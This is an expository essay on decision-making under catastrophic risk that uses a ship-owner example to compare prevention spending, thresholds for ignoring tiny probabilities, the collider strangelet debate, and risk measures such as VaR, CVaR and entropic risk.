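Whether more danger weakens the case for prevention depends on which danger has grown. Suppose the vessel's owner can replace a faulty boiler but can do nothing about storms:

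| Boiler hazard per trip | Storm hazard per trip | Deliveries gained by replacing the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 909 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9 |

Replacing the boiler is more worthwhile if the boiler is more dangerous, but much less worthwhile if storms are more dangerous. The paradox therefore still holds for the danger from storms. It also holds for a permanent cut in risk of a fixed size, as the drop from 111r to 1r showed, so it matters whether spending removes a fixed amount of risk or a share of it.

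*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models a choice that Growiec and Prettner leave out: how much of their income people spend, over ten years, on reducing a one-time risk that artificial intelligence wipes out humanity. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk without any spending is 0.5%, 15.8% if it is 1%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. Other threats to humanity would enter the model through the discount factor, so, like the storms, they would reduce the spending.

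The percentages rest on rough guesses, such as that no amount of money could remove more than half of the risk. When Jones varied the guesses at random ten million times, the best amount to spend was zero in about a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The people in his model aren't strictly risk-neutral, because they value extra income less as they get richer, but a risk-neutral planner would also spend more as the removable risk grew.

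Economists have found a similar split in what people would pay to protect their own lives. *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay* (2024) credits Eeckhoudt and Hammitt with the "why bother" effect, in which people want less protection from one risk the more likely a later one is to kill them. The study's large survey found that demand for programmes against an illness rose with people's estimate of their risk from it and fell with their estimate of their risk from other illnesses.

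For individuals, the risk of death also changes the value of money. Pratt and Zeckhauser's *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* describes a "dead-anyway" effect, in which someone likely to die will pay more for a better chance of survival because she has little use for money if she dies. Breyer and Felder's *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2005) shows that with no insurance and no heirs, a person with a 50% chance of survival would pay twice as much for a small improvement in her chances as one who is almost certain to live. The effect can reverse if she wants to provide for her family and most of her wealth is future earnings, which her family would lose if she died. Her savings then matter most if she dies, so a higher risk makes her less willing to spend them.

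### Caution near ruin

If the planner's actions change the hazard, she has a reason for caution that works against her impatience. In the fishery, collapse may be more likely when the stock is low, so each fish left in the sea also helps to protect the rest. Polasky and colleagues report that earlier research on this case reached no general answer, because either effect can be stronger. If the hazard falls in a straight line from 20% a year for an empty sea to zero for a full one, the manager in the example above still maximises expected revenue, but she does so by keeping the stock at 62.5% of capacity, compared with 47.5% if there were no danger.

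Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies the same kind of caution in a simpler model. The state S is the planner's distance from a catastrophe at zero, like a gambler's remaining money. At each step she chooses between a safe action, which changes S by a fixed amount s, and a risky one, which adds a win w with probability p and otherwise subtracts a loss L. Her reward is the change in S, and she discounts future rewards by a factor β per step. She has no aversion to risk and uses the true probabilities.

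Let V(S) be the highest expected total she can achieve from state S. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which compares the two actions by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever each action leads:

V(S) = max{ s + βV(S + s), p[w + βV(S + w)] + (1 − p)[−L + βV(S − L)] }

At zero or below, V is a fixed penalty and the process is over.

In Chen's main example, the safe action adds 1 point. The risky one adds 24 points with probability 0.65 and loses 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95 and the penalty for catastrophe is 100 points. In the 30 states where a single loss would ruin the planner, the best policy is to take the safe action and climb one point at a time until a single loss would no longer cause ruin, even though a comparison of immediate rewards always favours the risky action. The extra average gain of 4.1 points doesn't make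 up for a 35% chance of ending the game.

The penalty explains some of this caution. A planner far from ruin values her future at about 5.1/(1 − 0.95), or 102 points, so a penalty of 100 roughly doubles what she has to lose. Someone who thought ruin was bad only because it ends the rewards would set the penalty to zero and might gamble in some of those 30 states.

Chen solved the model for 495 combinations of payoffs, probabilities and discount factors. The planner played safe near the catastrophe and took the risky action further away whenever both actions improved her position on average and the risky one improved it more, a condition Chen calls growth. The same pattern appeared when Chen added random noise to the moves, and when a learning program had to find a policy by trial and error. The program played up to half a million games, each of which ended if it reached the catastrophe. Unlike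 a captain, it could learn from ruin because it could start another game.

### How much more a loss matters than a gain

Chen also measures "loss sensitivity", which is the drop in the planner's prospects (V) after a loss divided by the rise after a win. It is highest near the edge of the safe zone and settles at a constant level far from ruin.

The formula for the plateau comes from the shortfall, which is the difference between V(S) and the 102 points that the future would be worth with no catastrophe to fear. Far from ruin, the planner always takes the risky action, so the shortfall now equals the discounted average of the shortfalls after a win and after a loss. A shortfall that shrinks by a constant factor z for every w points of distance satisfies this condition if

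β[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1

where r = L/w is the size of a loss relative to a win and z lies between 0 and 1. A win multiplies the shortfall by z and a loss multiplies it by z^(−r), so the plateau is

(z^(−r) − 1)/(1 − z)

In the example, p = 0.65, β = 0.95 and r = 30/24 = 1.25, which gives z ≈ 0.600. If the shortfall is 10 points, a win reduces it by about 4.0 and a loss increases it by about 8.9, which is about 2.23 times as much. Across the 343 growth cases Chen used to check the formula, the median error was 0.14%.

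The fact that the planner's losses are larger than her wins explains little of the result. The plateau would still be 2.14 if wins and losses were equal in size. It rises to 4.34 if the probability of winning is 0.80 and falls to 1.55 if it is 0.55.

These figures are close to prospect theory's estimate that people typically weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains. Chen claims only that an irreversible catastrophe is enough to produce similar patterns in a planner with no special dislike of losses, not that this explains human behaviour. People also show these patterns in single choices over small sums, where ruin isn't possible.

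The plateau doesn't measure caution either, because it describes states far from ruin, where the planner always takes the risky action and the drop and the rise in V are both very small. When Chen made the planner more impatient, the plateau went up, although an impatient planner has less future value to lose.

### Gambling when ruin is near

The same planner behaves differently in what Chen calls decline, where both actions make her position worse on average and the risky one worsens it faster. In one example, the safe action loses 16 points at every step. The risky one gains 30 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 otherwise, an average loss of 18. The best policy is to gamble in the 16 states nearest the catastrophe, even though she should always choose the safe action if she looks only one step ahead. Chen found that the best policy included gambling in the states closest to ruin in all 69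 declining cases.

In those states, the safe action leads straight to ruin. From 10 points away, it brings the catastrophe at the next step for certain, while the gamble gives the planner a 40% chance of moving to 40 points and surviving for at least a few more steps. With this example's penalty of 100,000 points and discount factor of 0.95, the safe action is worth −95,016 points and the gamble about −86,800. Gambling loses her an extra 2 points on average, which hardly matters next to that difference.

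No policy lets her avoid the catastrophe forever, because every available action moves her towards it on average. She gambles to delay it because she discounts the penalty, so it counts for less the later it comes. If she didn't discount, the penalty would count the same whenever it came, and she would lose this reason to gamble. She might still have another reason if each extra step brought some benefit of its own, as each trip does for the vessel.

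A severe penalty for ruin therefore makes the planner careful while she has a safe way out, but it can make her reckless when every option is dangerous. A captain whose ship is sinking may do best to risk an uncharted channel that he would never otherwise enter.

### Caution that does and doesn't need risk aversion

A planner with no risk aversion will still give up some reward now for a larger expected reward later. With no time limit, the vessel's owner takes the long route for this reason alone. For a similar reason, the fishery manager leaves more fish in the sea and Chen's planner plays safe near the edge. Spending on prevention can also pay for itself this way, provided other dangers don't cut the future short.

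She may also be cautious because ruin is bad in itself. Over 1,000 days, the short route brings 144 more deliveries than the long one but raises the chance of sinking from 4.9% to 63%. If those are her only two options and she counts losing the ship and crew as worse than losing about 247 deliveries, she will prefer the long route. She is still maximising expected value, but it is hard to justify the figure she puts on the loss.

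Without such a figure, an owner who cares only about expected deliveries is cautious only while she has enough future reward to protect. Over 1,000 days, she would reject the long route in favour of the plan that switches to the short one partway, even though that plan has a 53% chance of sinking the vessel. With no time limit, she would be indifferent between the short route and a new one that was ten times as dangerous per trip but brought just over ten times the reward. She would accept any risk short of certain loss if the reward were high enough.

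An owner who turns down the extra expected deliveries because she can't accept a 53% chance of losing the ship is using a standard other than expected value. She may be risk-averse, or she may have set a limit on the probability of losing the ship that she won't exceed for any number of deliveries.

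## Whether a small enough probability may be ignored

An owner who refuses a 53% chance of losing her ship gives the loss more weight than an expected-value calculation does. Some mathematicians and philosophers have defended the opposite approach to very small probabilities, which is to give them no weight. They argue that nobody has enough attention for every possible danger, and that a planner who tries to multiply every probability by its stakes may find that one enormous but barely credible outcome determines everything she does. They conclude that she may treat any probability below some threshold as zero.

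### How the threshold arose

In 1713, the Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described a game in which the prize doubles with every failed attempt. In a later version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 1 coin if this happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on. Each further toss is half as likely to be the winning one but pays twice as much, so each adds half a coin to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Yet Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. In a letter of 1714, translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), he concluded that cases with a very small probability must count for nothing, however much they pay. In *Art of Conjecturing*, his uncle Jacob Bernoulli had already called something "morally certain" if its probability comes very close to complete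 certainty.

The French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold for ignoring small probabilities in an essay of 1777, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translate in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. According to mortality tables, a 56-year-old man had a 1 in 10,190 chance of dying within a day. Buffon reasoned that people fear death more than anything else, yet a healthy man of that age doesn't worry about dying today. He concluded that no probability of 1 in 10,000 or less should "occupy for a single moment the heart or the mind". Daniel Bernoulli liked the method but pointed out that the tables include people who are already ill and do worry, so he suggested 1 in 100,000.

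The idea has modern defenders. Monton (2019), in *How to avoid maximizing expected utility*, named it "Nicolausian discounting" after Nicolas Bernoulli. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Monton suggests a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion and thinks that people may reasonably choose different ones. The last column of the table gives the time it takes for a risk at each threshold to reach an even chance of happening, if someone runs it once a day:

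| Proposed by | Threshold | Time to an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 19 years |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | 190 years |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | 275 years |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 3.8 trillion years |

Regulators have a similar practice, the *de minimis* rule, named after the legal maxim that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives an example from Britain's rules on burying solid nuclear waste. The risk of serious harm to health had to be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and operators had to keep looking for ways to reduce it until it was below 1 in a million.

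This rule releases the operator from further effort once the annual risk is down to 1 in a million, but it doesn't count that risk as zero. It applies to the people most at risk from one site, usually a few hundred at most. For 300 people, that risk means one case of serious harm in about 3,300 years. If 60 million people faced the same risk, there would be about 60 cases a year.

### What the premises support

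Limited attention is a good reason not to search for every conceivable danger, but a poor reason to ignore one that somebody has already measured. The vessel's owner knows the hazard on each route, and using the figure 0.001 takes her no more effort than using zero. How much attention a danger deserves also depends on what she could lose.

Buffon's argument relied on what people don't fear, which is weak evidence of what they can safely ignore. In the experiments described earlier, people neglected losses with probabilities of 2% to 15%, and the same reasoning would justify ignoring those too. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010) reports experimental support for the claim that people neglect small probabilities, but this doesn't show that they should.

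Buffon himself raised the case of a man who receives money for safekeeping and writes a note of it the same day, in case he dies before the next. He answered that the man writes the note for his friend's peace of mind. But the friend would have no use for the note if the chance of sudden death were zero.

The second premise is more convincing. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for a little money. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the value of happy days has no upper limit, he can keep raising the offer until paying him maximises expected value.

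One response is to cap the value of outcomes and leave the probabilities alone, as Gabriel Cramer proposed to Nicolas Bernoulli in 1728. Cramer calculated that if sums above about 17 million coins gave him no more pleasure, the St. Petersburg game was worth only 13 coins to him. He could work out how much wealth he was able to enjoy, but never the point at which a probability becomes zero. Bernoulli replied that people turn the game down because they are almost sure to lose, not because they have no use for more millions.

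Neither remedy is necessary for the vessel. "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" argues that worries about Pascal's mugger don't apply to probabilities of 1 in a million or more, and both of the vessel's hazards are far more likely than that. The stakes are also limited, since the most the owner can lose is her ship, its crew and its future deliveries.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose the owner ignores any probability below 1 in 500 per trip. Both routes then look safe, so she takes the short one because it is faster. She expects to make 1,000 deliveries in 1,000 days, but she loses the vessel in 63% of cases and makes 632 deliveries on average. If she applies the same threshold to the whole 1,000-day plan, she doesn't ignore the risk on either route, because the chance of loss is far above 1 in 500 on both.

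Maximising expected deliveries also favours the short route if the owner plans for 1,000 days, but not if she plans for 10,000. If she ignored the hazard for 10,000 days, she would average only about a quarter as many deliveries as she could make by the long route.

Buffon also gave an example involving repetition, but it weakens his case. He imagined a man who buys a ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and 10,000 blanks. To cure him of hope, Buffon suggested betting him at equal odds that he would die before he won. But that bet is fair only if the man has a one-half chance of winning the lottery before he dies. If he is 56 and lives for another 15 years, he has a 42% chance of winning, so his hope is reasonable.

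Ignoring small probabilities can also lead people to skip precautions. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance of serious injury from crossing a road without looking both ways at very roughly 8 in a million. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would never look. If she crossed one road a day for 60 years, she would have about a 16% chance of serious injury.

Defenders can reply that she should judge the habit rather than the single crossing. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes this view of seat belts. A seat belt makes very little difference on any one drive, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and a driver can treat wearing one as a general commitment to reducing that risk.

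The reply works for seat belts, but it is unclear how long a plan should be. On the short route, two trips carry a combined risk of 0.1999%, just under 1 in 500, while three carry 0.2997%. The owner would therefore always ignore the hazard if she planned two trips at a time, but always count it if she planned three. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, also argues for considering each decision as part of a whole series, but as a reason to maximise expected value. Once the owner has added up the risk over the whole series, she may no longer need a threshold.

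It is also unclear whose actions to include. A *Summary* of Kosonen's later work on the subject gives an estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of human extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. If the effect is proportional to spending, a gift of $1,000 would reduce the risk by at least 1 in 100 billion. Whether that effect is small enough to ignore may depend on whether one considers the donor's gift alone or everyone's contributions together.

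### How to divide up the outcomes

Even if the owner judges the whole plan, she can still go wrong by dividing its outcomes too finely. The vessel has a 63% chance of sinking within 1,000 trips. But she could split that outcome into 1,000 separate ones, such as "it sinks on trip 1" and "it sinks on trip 2", none of which has a probability above 0.1%. If she ignored each of them, she would again treat the route as safe.

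Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game in which every outcome has a probability below the threshold for being ignored. The player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but a player who ignored tiny probabilities would have no outcomes left to evaluate.

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, propose a repair called tail discounting. The planner ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those in the two tails, except to break ties. An outcome is in the bad tail if the probability of getting that outcome or anything worse is no higher than the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 500, an owner who plans 1,000 short trips ignores only the outcomes in which the vessel sinks on the first or second trip. She counts the other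 sinkings in full, however she describes them. But if she plans one trip at a time, she still ignores the hazard, so the length of the plan matters as much as before.

Tail discounting also makes too much depend on tiny differences near the threshold. A 0.19% chance of losing an entire fleet would count for less than a 0.21% chance of one late delivery. Beckstead and Thomas, who don't endorse the repair they propose, call this kind of result untenable.

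*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) raises other objections to ignoring unlikely possibilities. A planner who ignores them becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, as the owner does between hazards of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. She also becomes indifferent between a small risk of a bad outcome and an equally small risk of a far worse one. According to a summary of Cibinel (2023), any precise way of deciding which outcomes to ignore, even one whose threshold varies with the context, leads either back to chasing tiny probabilities of enormous gains or to circular preferences.

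Nicolas Bernoulli wrote in 1728 that any limit would be arbitrary, because there is no more reason to treat a probability of 1/100 as zero than one of 1/99. When he set a limit anyway, he valued the coin game at 2 coins, and four years later at 2½. The difference came from whether he counted a probability of exactly 1/32 as zero. Blurring the limit would avoid this sharp jump, but the owner would still need to decide how to treat a risk in the blurred region.

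### Changing course without new information

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can also lead a planner to pay to undo her own decisions. Suppose storm warnings come on one day in ten, and a vessel that sails under a warning without a pilot has a 1% chance of sinking. The owner has booked a pilot who charges 100 coins if there is a warning and nothing otherwise. Her vessel is worth 50,000 coins, so on a day with a warning, the pilot prevents an average loss of 500 coins.

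Before she knows the weather, the chance of both a warning and a sinking is 0.1%. This is below her threshold of 1 in 500, so she treats it as zero. The booking then seems to cost her an average of 10 coins with no benefit, and she pays 5 coins to cancel it. If a warning comes, the risk of sinking rises to 1%, which is above her threshold, so she books the pilot again for 105 coins. She ends up poorer than if she had kept the original booking, by 5 coins if there is no warning and by 10 if there is.

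Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of choices that each look good to the person but together guarantee a loss. It works because she violates the axiom of independence, which says that her preference between two options shouldn't change when she has only some chance of getting either one, as long as that chance is the same for both and so is what happens otherwise. Kosonen considers such money pumps a difficult challenge for people who discount small probabilities. One response is to stick to a plan. The owner could cancel the pilot and refuse to rebook, but she would then sail into a storm with a 1% chance of sinking, which she thinks is too high to ignore.

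Judging the whole plan doesn't prevent such reversals, because the remaining risk shrinks as the plan nears its end. Suppose the owner pays for an inspection before every short trip because 1,000 trips together are dangerous. With two trips left, the remaining risk falls just below 1 in 500, and she stops paying, even though each trip is as dangerous as before and the ship may be just as valuable.

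### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Abandoning the threshold also causes problems if outcomes can be better or worse without limit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the prize is 10^50,000 years, but the chance of getting it is less than 1 in 10^21.

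Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every trade reckless, because that person gives up a certain good for a tiny chance of a better one. Someone who refuses at some point, however large the next prize, is timid. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the last but the final one isn't better than the first, which makes "better than" intransitive.

The same choice arises with catastrophes. A reckless planner would accept 1,000 years of suffering for certain to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much longer period. A timid planner would at some point let a possible outcome become worse by any amount to make it very slightly less likely.

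Maximising expected value is reckless if value has no limit. A reckless planner prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward. Capping value or ignoring probabilities below a threshold makes a planner timid. With a cap on how bad things can get, she might accept vastly more people suffering if a coin lands heads in return for one extra pleasant day for one person if it lands tails. Her choices could also depend on what has happened in distant galaxies, since that affects how close the world already is to the cap.

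Beckstead and Thomas don't find a satisfying solution to their paradox. It is a problem for general theories of rational choice, but it gives the vessel's owner little reason to adopt a threshold. Because her losses are limited, she can count every risk in full without becoming reckless.

### Rankings that must respond to rare events

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky instead argued that rare events should count. In a 2000 paper on catastrophic risks, she proposed three axioms for ranking uncertain prospects. First, the ranking must be continuous and linear, so that a slight change in the outcomes changes the score only slightly, and the score of a weighted combination of two prospects is the same combination of their scores. Second, it must be sensitive to rare events. Third, it must also be sensitive to frequent events, which rules out looking only at the extremes.

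In her sense, a ranking is insensitive to rare events if, for any two prospects, there is a small enough probability ε that changing what happens in events less likely than ε never reverses their order. A fixed threshold makes a ranking insensitive, and so does expected utility if utility is bounded. Suppose utility always lies between 0 and K, and one plan's expected utility is higher than another's by d. No change in an event with a probability below d/(2K) can reverse their order. An expected-utility planner with bounded utility therefore also has a threshold, but it falls as the stakes (K) rise or the gap between the plans (d) shrinks.

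Chichilnisky showed that a ranking which satisfies all three axioms has the form

score = λ × (average over all outcomes) + (1 − λ) × (value in the extremes)

where λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The first part is like expected utility. The second depends only on what happens in events whose probability shrinks towards zero.

Suppose storms come in grades 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and a storm of grade n has probability 1/2^n. An ordinary hull yields a payoff of 10 in storms up to grade 20 but breaks up in anything stronger, yielding zero. A reinforced hull always yields 9. The chance of a storm above grade 20 is about 1 in a million, so the ordinary hull has the higher average, almost 10. Its value in the extremes is zero, compared with 9 for the reinforced hull. If λ, the weight on the average, is 0.8, the ordinary hull scores about 8 and the reinforced one 9.

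This ranking has the opposite fault to a threshold. If the ordinary hull could withstand storms up to grade 60, the chance of losing the ship would fall to about 1 in 10^18, but the hull would still score 8. The axioms also don't fix the value of λ, which determines the ranking here. They apply only if there are events of arbitrarily small probability. The vessel's plans for 1,000 days have finitely many outcomes, so one of them is the least probable, and no rarer event exists to affect the second part of the score.

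### How small a risk to the whole world must be

These questions arose in practice in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn surrounding matter into more of the same until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists argued that such particles almost certainly can't exist. They also used evidence from nature to calculate upper limits on the risk. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years, and stars don't explode more often than expected.

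Arnon Dar and colleagues put the risk over the collider's ten-year life below 2 in 100 million. Wit Busza and colleagues obtained limits between 2 in 100 billion and 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions. Both groups at first presented their limits as enough to show that the experiment was safe.

Kent multiplied the two risks by the world's population of 6 billion, which gives 120 expected deaths for a risk of 2 in 100 million and 60,000 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. He argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the lower risk shouldn't be acceptable either. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the panel assessing the risk for the European laboratory CERN, called the multiplication "absurd". Busza's group withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent's criticism but maintained that the theoretical arguments were sufficient.

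Dar's group also overlooked how risks add up when it claimed that its limit made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, and at a risk of 2 in 100 million per period, the chance of destroying the Earth would be 63%, the same as the vessel's chance of sinking over 1,000 days on the short route.

An upper limit isn't an estimate, however, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero. He argued that if the limit is the only evidence, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. Someone who also trusts the theoretical arguments can reasonably think the expected number of deaths is far below 120.

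Kent then asked what limit would match existing policy. The British waste rules aimed to keep the risk of events that might kill about five people below 1 in a million a year. For an event that kills 6 billion, keeping expected deaths equally low requires a risk below about 10^−15 a year. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years at a population of 10 billion, extinction would also prevent about 10^17 future lives, and counting them lowers the limit to 10^−22 a year.

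These calculations assume that 6 billion deaths are at least 6 billion times as bad as one. Kent regarded this as a principle of risk analysis, but people don't always choose that way. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed surveys that asked people to choose between risks with the same expected number of deaths. The studies more often found a preference for risking many deaths at once than for spreading the deaths more evenly. The choices were hypothetical and mostly involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so they are weak evidence of how people would weigh the end of the world. They also don't settle what policy ought to be.

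A limit of 10^−22 a year would also be very hard to verify, because the chance of an error in the physics behind the calculation is surely far greater than that. Kent doubted that even the published limits meant much without a measure of confidence in their assumptions. He also granted that a full comparison would include the benefits of the research, which might conceivably save many lives.

### Small risks and unavoidable ones

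Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a different standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid large enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. People might survive the impact, so under this test an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion a year.

This test conflates two reasons for ignoring a risk, that it is small and that no available action changes it. If the owner faces the same daily chance of a rogue wave on either route, she can ignore that chance when comparing the routes' safety, even if it is large. She still has to count it when deciding how much safety is worth, because it acts like a discount rate on later deliveries. The difference in risk between the routes is small, at 0.0009 per trip, but she can avoid that extra risk by taking the safer route.

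Kent objected to the asteroid test for this reason. He pointed out that everyone alive will die of something, but that this wouldn't excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent. The asteroid risk slightly weakens his own case, since an asteroid might end humanity before the billion years are up. At 1 in 100 million a year, that risk would reduce the expected future to about 100 million years and raise the limit from 10^−22 to 10^−21. Asteroid strikes may also be avoidable, because people might learn to deflect asteroids.

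Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, asks whether discounting small probabilities would remove the case for protecting future generations. According to a *Summary* of the paper, she answers three arguments that it would. The first is that extinction is too improbable to matter. The second is that too few people will live in the future to matter so much, once one ignores unlikely outcomes such as space settlement. The third is that any one person's chance of preventing extinction is too small. The size of the risk and the chance of preventing it are separate questions, because extinction might be fairly likely even if one person could do almost nothing about it. Conversely, any risk from the collider was tiny, but the people in charge could have avoided it completely by not switching the machine on.

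## Measures of risk that give the worst outcomes extra weight

A risk measure summarizes the distribution of a plan's outcomes in one number, as the average does, but it gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. The planner then picks the plan with the best number. Rare catastrophes therefore count for more in the decision, whereas a planner who ignores small probabilities leaves them out.

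### Four measures of one gamble

Suppose a voyage earns 100 coins with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01. The average is 89 coins.

Value at risk (VaR) is the payoff at the edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

VaR_α(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) is at least α

The 5% VaR of the voyage is 100 coins. The loss occurs only in the worst 1% of cases, beyond the 5% cutoff, so the VaR would still be 100 if the possible loss were a million coins. VaR can also give odd results when risks are combined. Six independent voyages of this kind have a 5.9% chance of at least one loss, so their combined 5% VaR is −500 coins, although each alone has a VaR of 100.

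Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average payoff within the worst fraction α:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α VaR_u(X) du

The worst 5% of cases consist of the 1% with the loss and another 4% with the gain, so the 5% CVaR is (0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.04 × 100)/0.05 = −120 coins. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent definition, in which CVaR is the lowest average that an opponent could produce by multiplying the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. At the 5% level (α = 0.05), the opponent can multiply the chance of the loss by 20, from 1% to 20%, and the average is again 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120 coins.

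Entropic risk is the sure payment that a planner with exponential utility would find just as good as the gamble:

entropic risk = −(1/θ) × ln E[e^(−θX)]

E stands for the average, and θ sets the degree of risk aversion. The measure approaches the ordinary average when θ is close to zero and moves towards the worst outcome as θ grows. The voyage is worth about 80 coins at θ = 0.001 and about −540 at θ = 0.01. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure for costs.

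Entropic value at risk (EVaR) uses a tail level α in place of a fixed θ:

EVaR_α(X) = the highest value, over all θ > 0, of −(1/θ) × ln(E[e^(−θX)]/α)

EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level, and here it is far lower. The 5% EVaR is about −744 coins, which would be the average if the chance of the loss were 77%.

The answers depend heavily on the parameter:

| Tail level α | 0.5% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
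|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | −1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR | −1,000 | −120 | 45 | 78 |
| EVaR | −1,000 | −744 | −449 | −205 |

| θ | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk | 88 | 80 | −540 | −954 |

If the vessel can stay in port and earn nothing, an owner who uses CVaR should send it out only if her α is above 11%. With EVaR, α must be above 88%, and with entropic risk, θ must be below about 0.0034. These are different attitudes to the same known odds, and she can't determine which to adopt from the mathematics. With entropic risk, her choice of θ also depends on the units of the payoffs. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, she would have to divide θ by ten to keep the same preferences, but α would not change for CVaR or EVaR.

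### The two routes again

The measures also disagree about the two routes. This table scores the number of deliveries over 1,000 days:

| Measure | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 632 | 488 |
| 5% VaR | 51 | 500 |
| 5% CVaR | 25 | 254 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.001 | 566 | 485 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.01 | 239 | 412 |

In the worst 5% of cases, a vessel on the short route sinks within about its first 51 trips, which is why that route's CVaR is so low. The long route's VaR equals the full 500 deliveries only because its chance of sinking, 4.9%, is just below 5%. The long route has the higher CVaR at every tail level up to about 71%, so an owner who uses CVaR at any ordinary tail level will choose it. Under entropic risk, the preferred route changes from the short one to the long one at a value of θ between 0.002 and 0.003.

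The plan of making 127 long trips and then switching to the short route has the best average of the three plans, but its 5% CVaR is about 125 deliveries, roughly half the long route's.

### Scoring the whole plan or each step

An owner can apply a risk measure once, to the total payoff of the whole plan, and choose the policy with the best score. Mirzanejad and colleagues call this resolute planning, because she has to commit to the policy at the start. Alternatively, she can use a nested or iterated measure, which means working backwards and reapplying the measure at every step to the next reward plus the score of wherever that step leads. The two methods always agree when the measure is the ordinary average, but they can lead to opposite choices when it is CVaR.

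Suppose a voyage earns 100 coins in calm weather, which has probability 0.9. In a storm, the captain can shelter and lose 50 coins, or press on, with an 80% chance of losing nothing and a 20% chance of losing 200 coins. Before departure, the owner compares these choices by their 10% CVaR, the average result in the worst 10% of cases. Those cases are the storms, so the CVaR is −50 if the captain shelters and −40 if he presses on. She therefore tells him to press on.

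Then a storm comes. If she now applies the 10% CVaR to what can still happen, the worst 10% of cases after pressing on are all losses of 200 coins, so sheltering looks much better. She abandons her plan, although it already allowed for a storm. The result is −50 instead of −40 by her original standard, so before departure she would have paid up to 10 coins to bind the captain to the plan.

A nested measure prevents this reversal. The owner first scores the storm at −50, the value of her better choice there, and then uses that figure to score the voyage, so she will still want to follow her plan when a storm comes.

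But nesting can make her far too cautious. Suppose she plans 100 trips, each earning 10 coins with probability 0.9 and losing 10 otherwise. Under a nested 10% CVaR, every trip counts as a loss, for a total of −1,000 coins, so she would keep the vessel in port. Yet the probability that all 100 trips fail is only 1 in 10^100. The 10% CVaR of the total is about +690 coins, because bad trips are spread among many good ones. The opponent in Rigter and colleagues' definition can make a whole sequence of events at most 10 times as likely when she scores the total, whereas nesting lets him multiply the probability by up to 10 again at every step.

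A nested measure can be less harsh than one applied to the total. On the vessel's two routes, a nested 5% CVaR amounts to multiplying the hazard of each trip by 20, to 2% on the short route and 0.2% on the long one. The scores over 1,000 days are 49 and 316 deliveries, compared with 25 and 254 for the CVaR of the total. The vessel can sink only once, so there are no repeated setbacks to average out over the plan.

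Under entropic risk, the best choice is the same whether one decides in advance or partway through, provided rewards are added without discounting. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so money already earned multiplies every option's score by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. The owner of the storm-threatened vessel would have her captain press on at θ = 0.001 and shelter at θ = 0.01, whether she decided before departure or after the storm had come.

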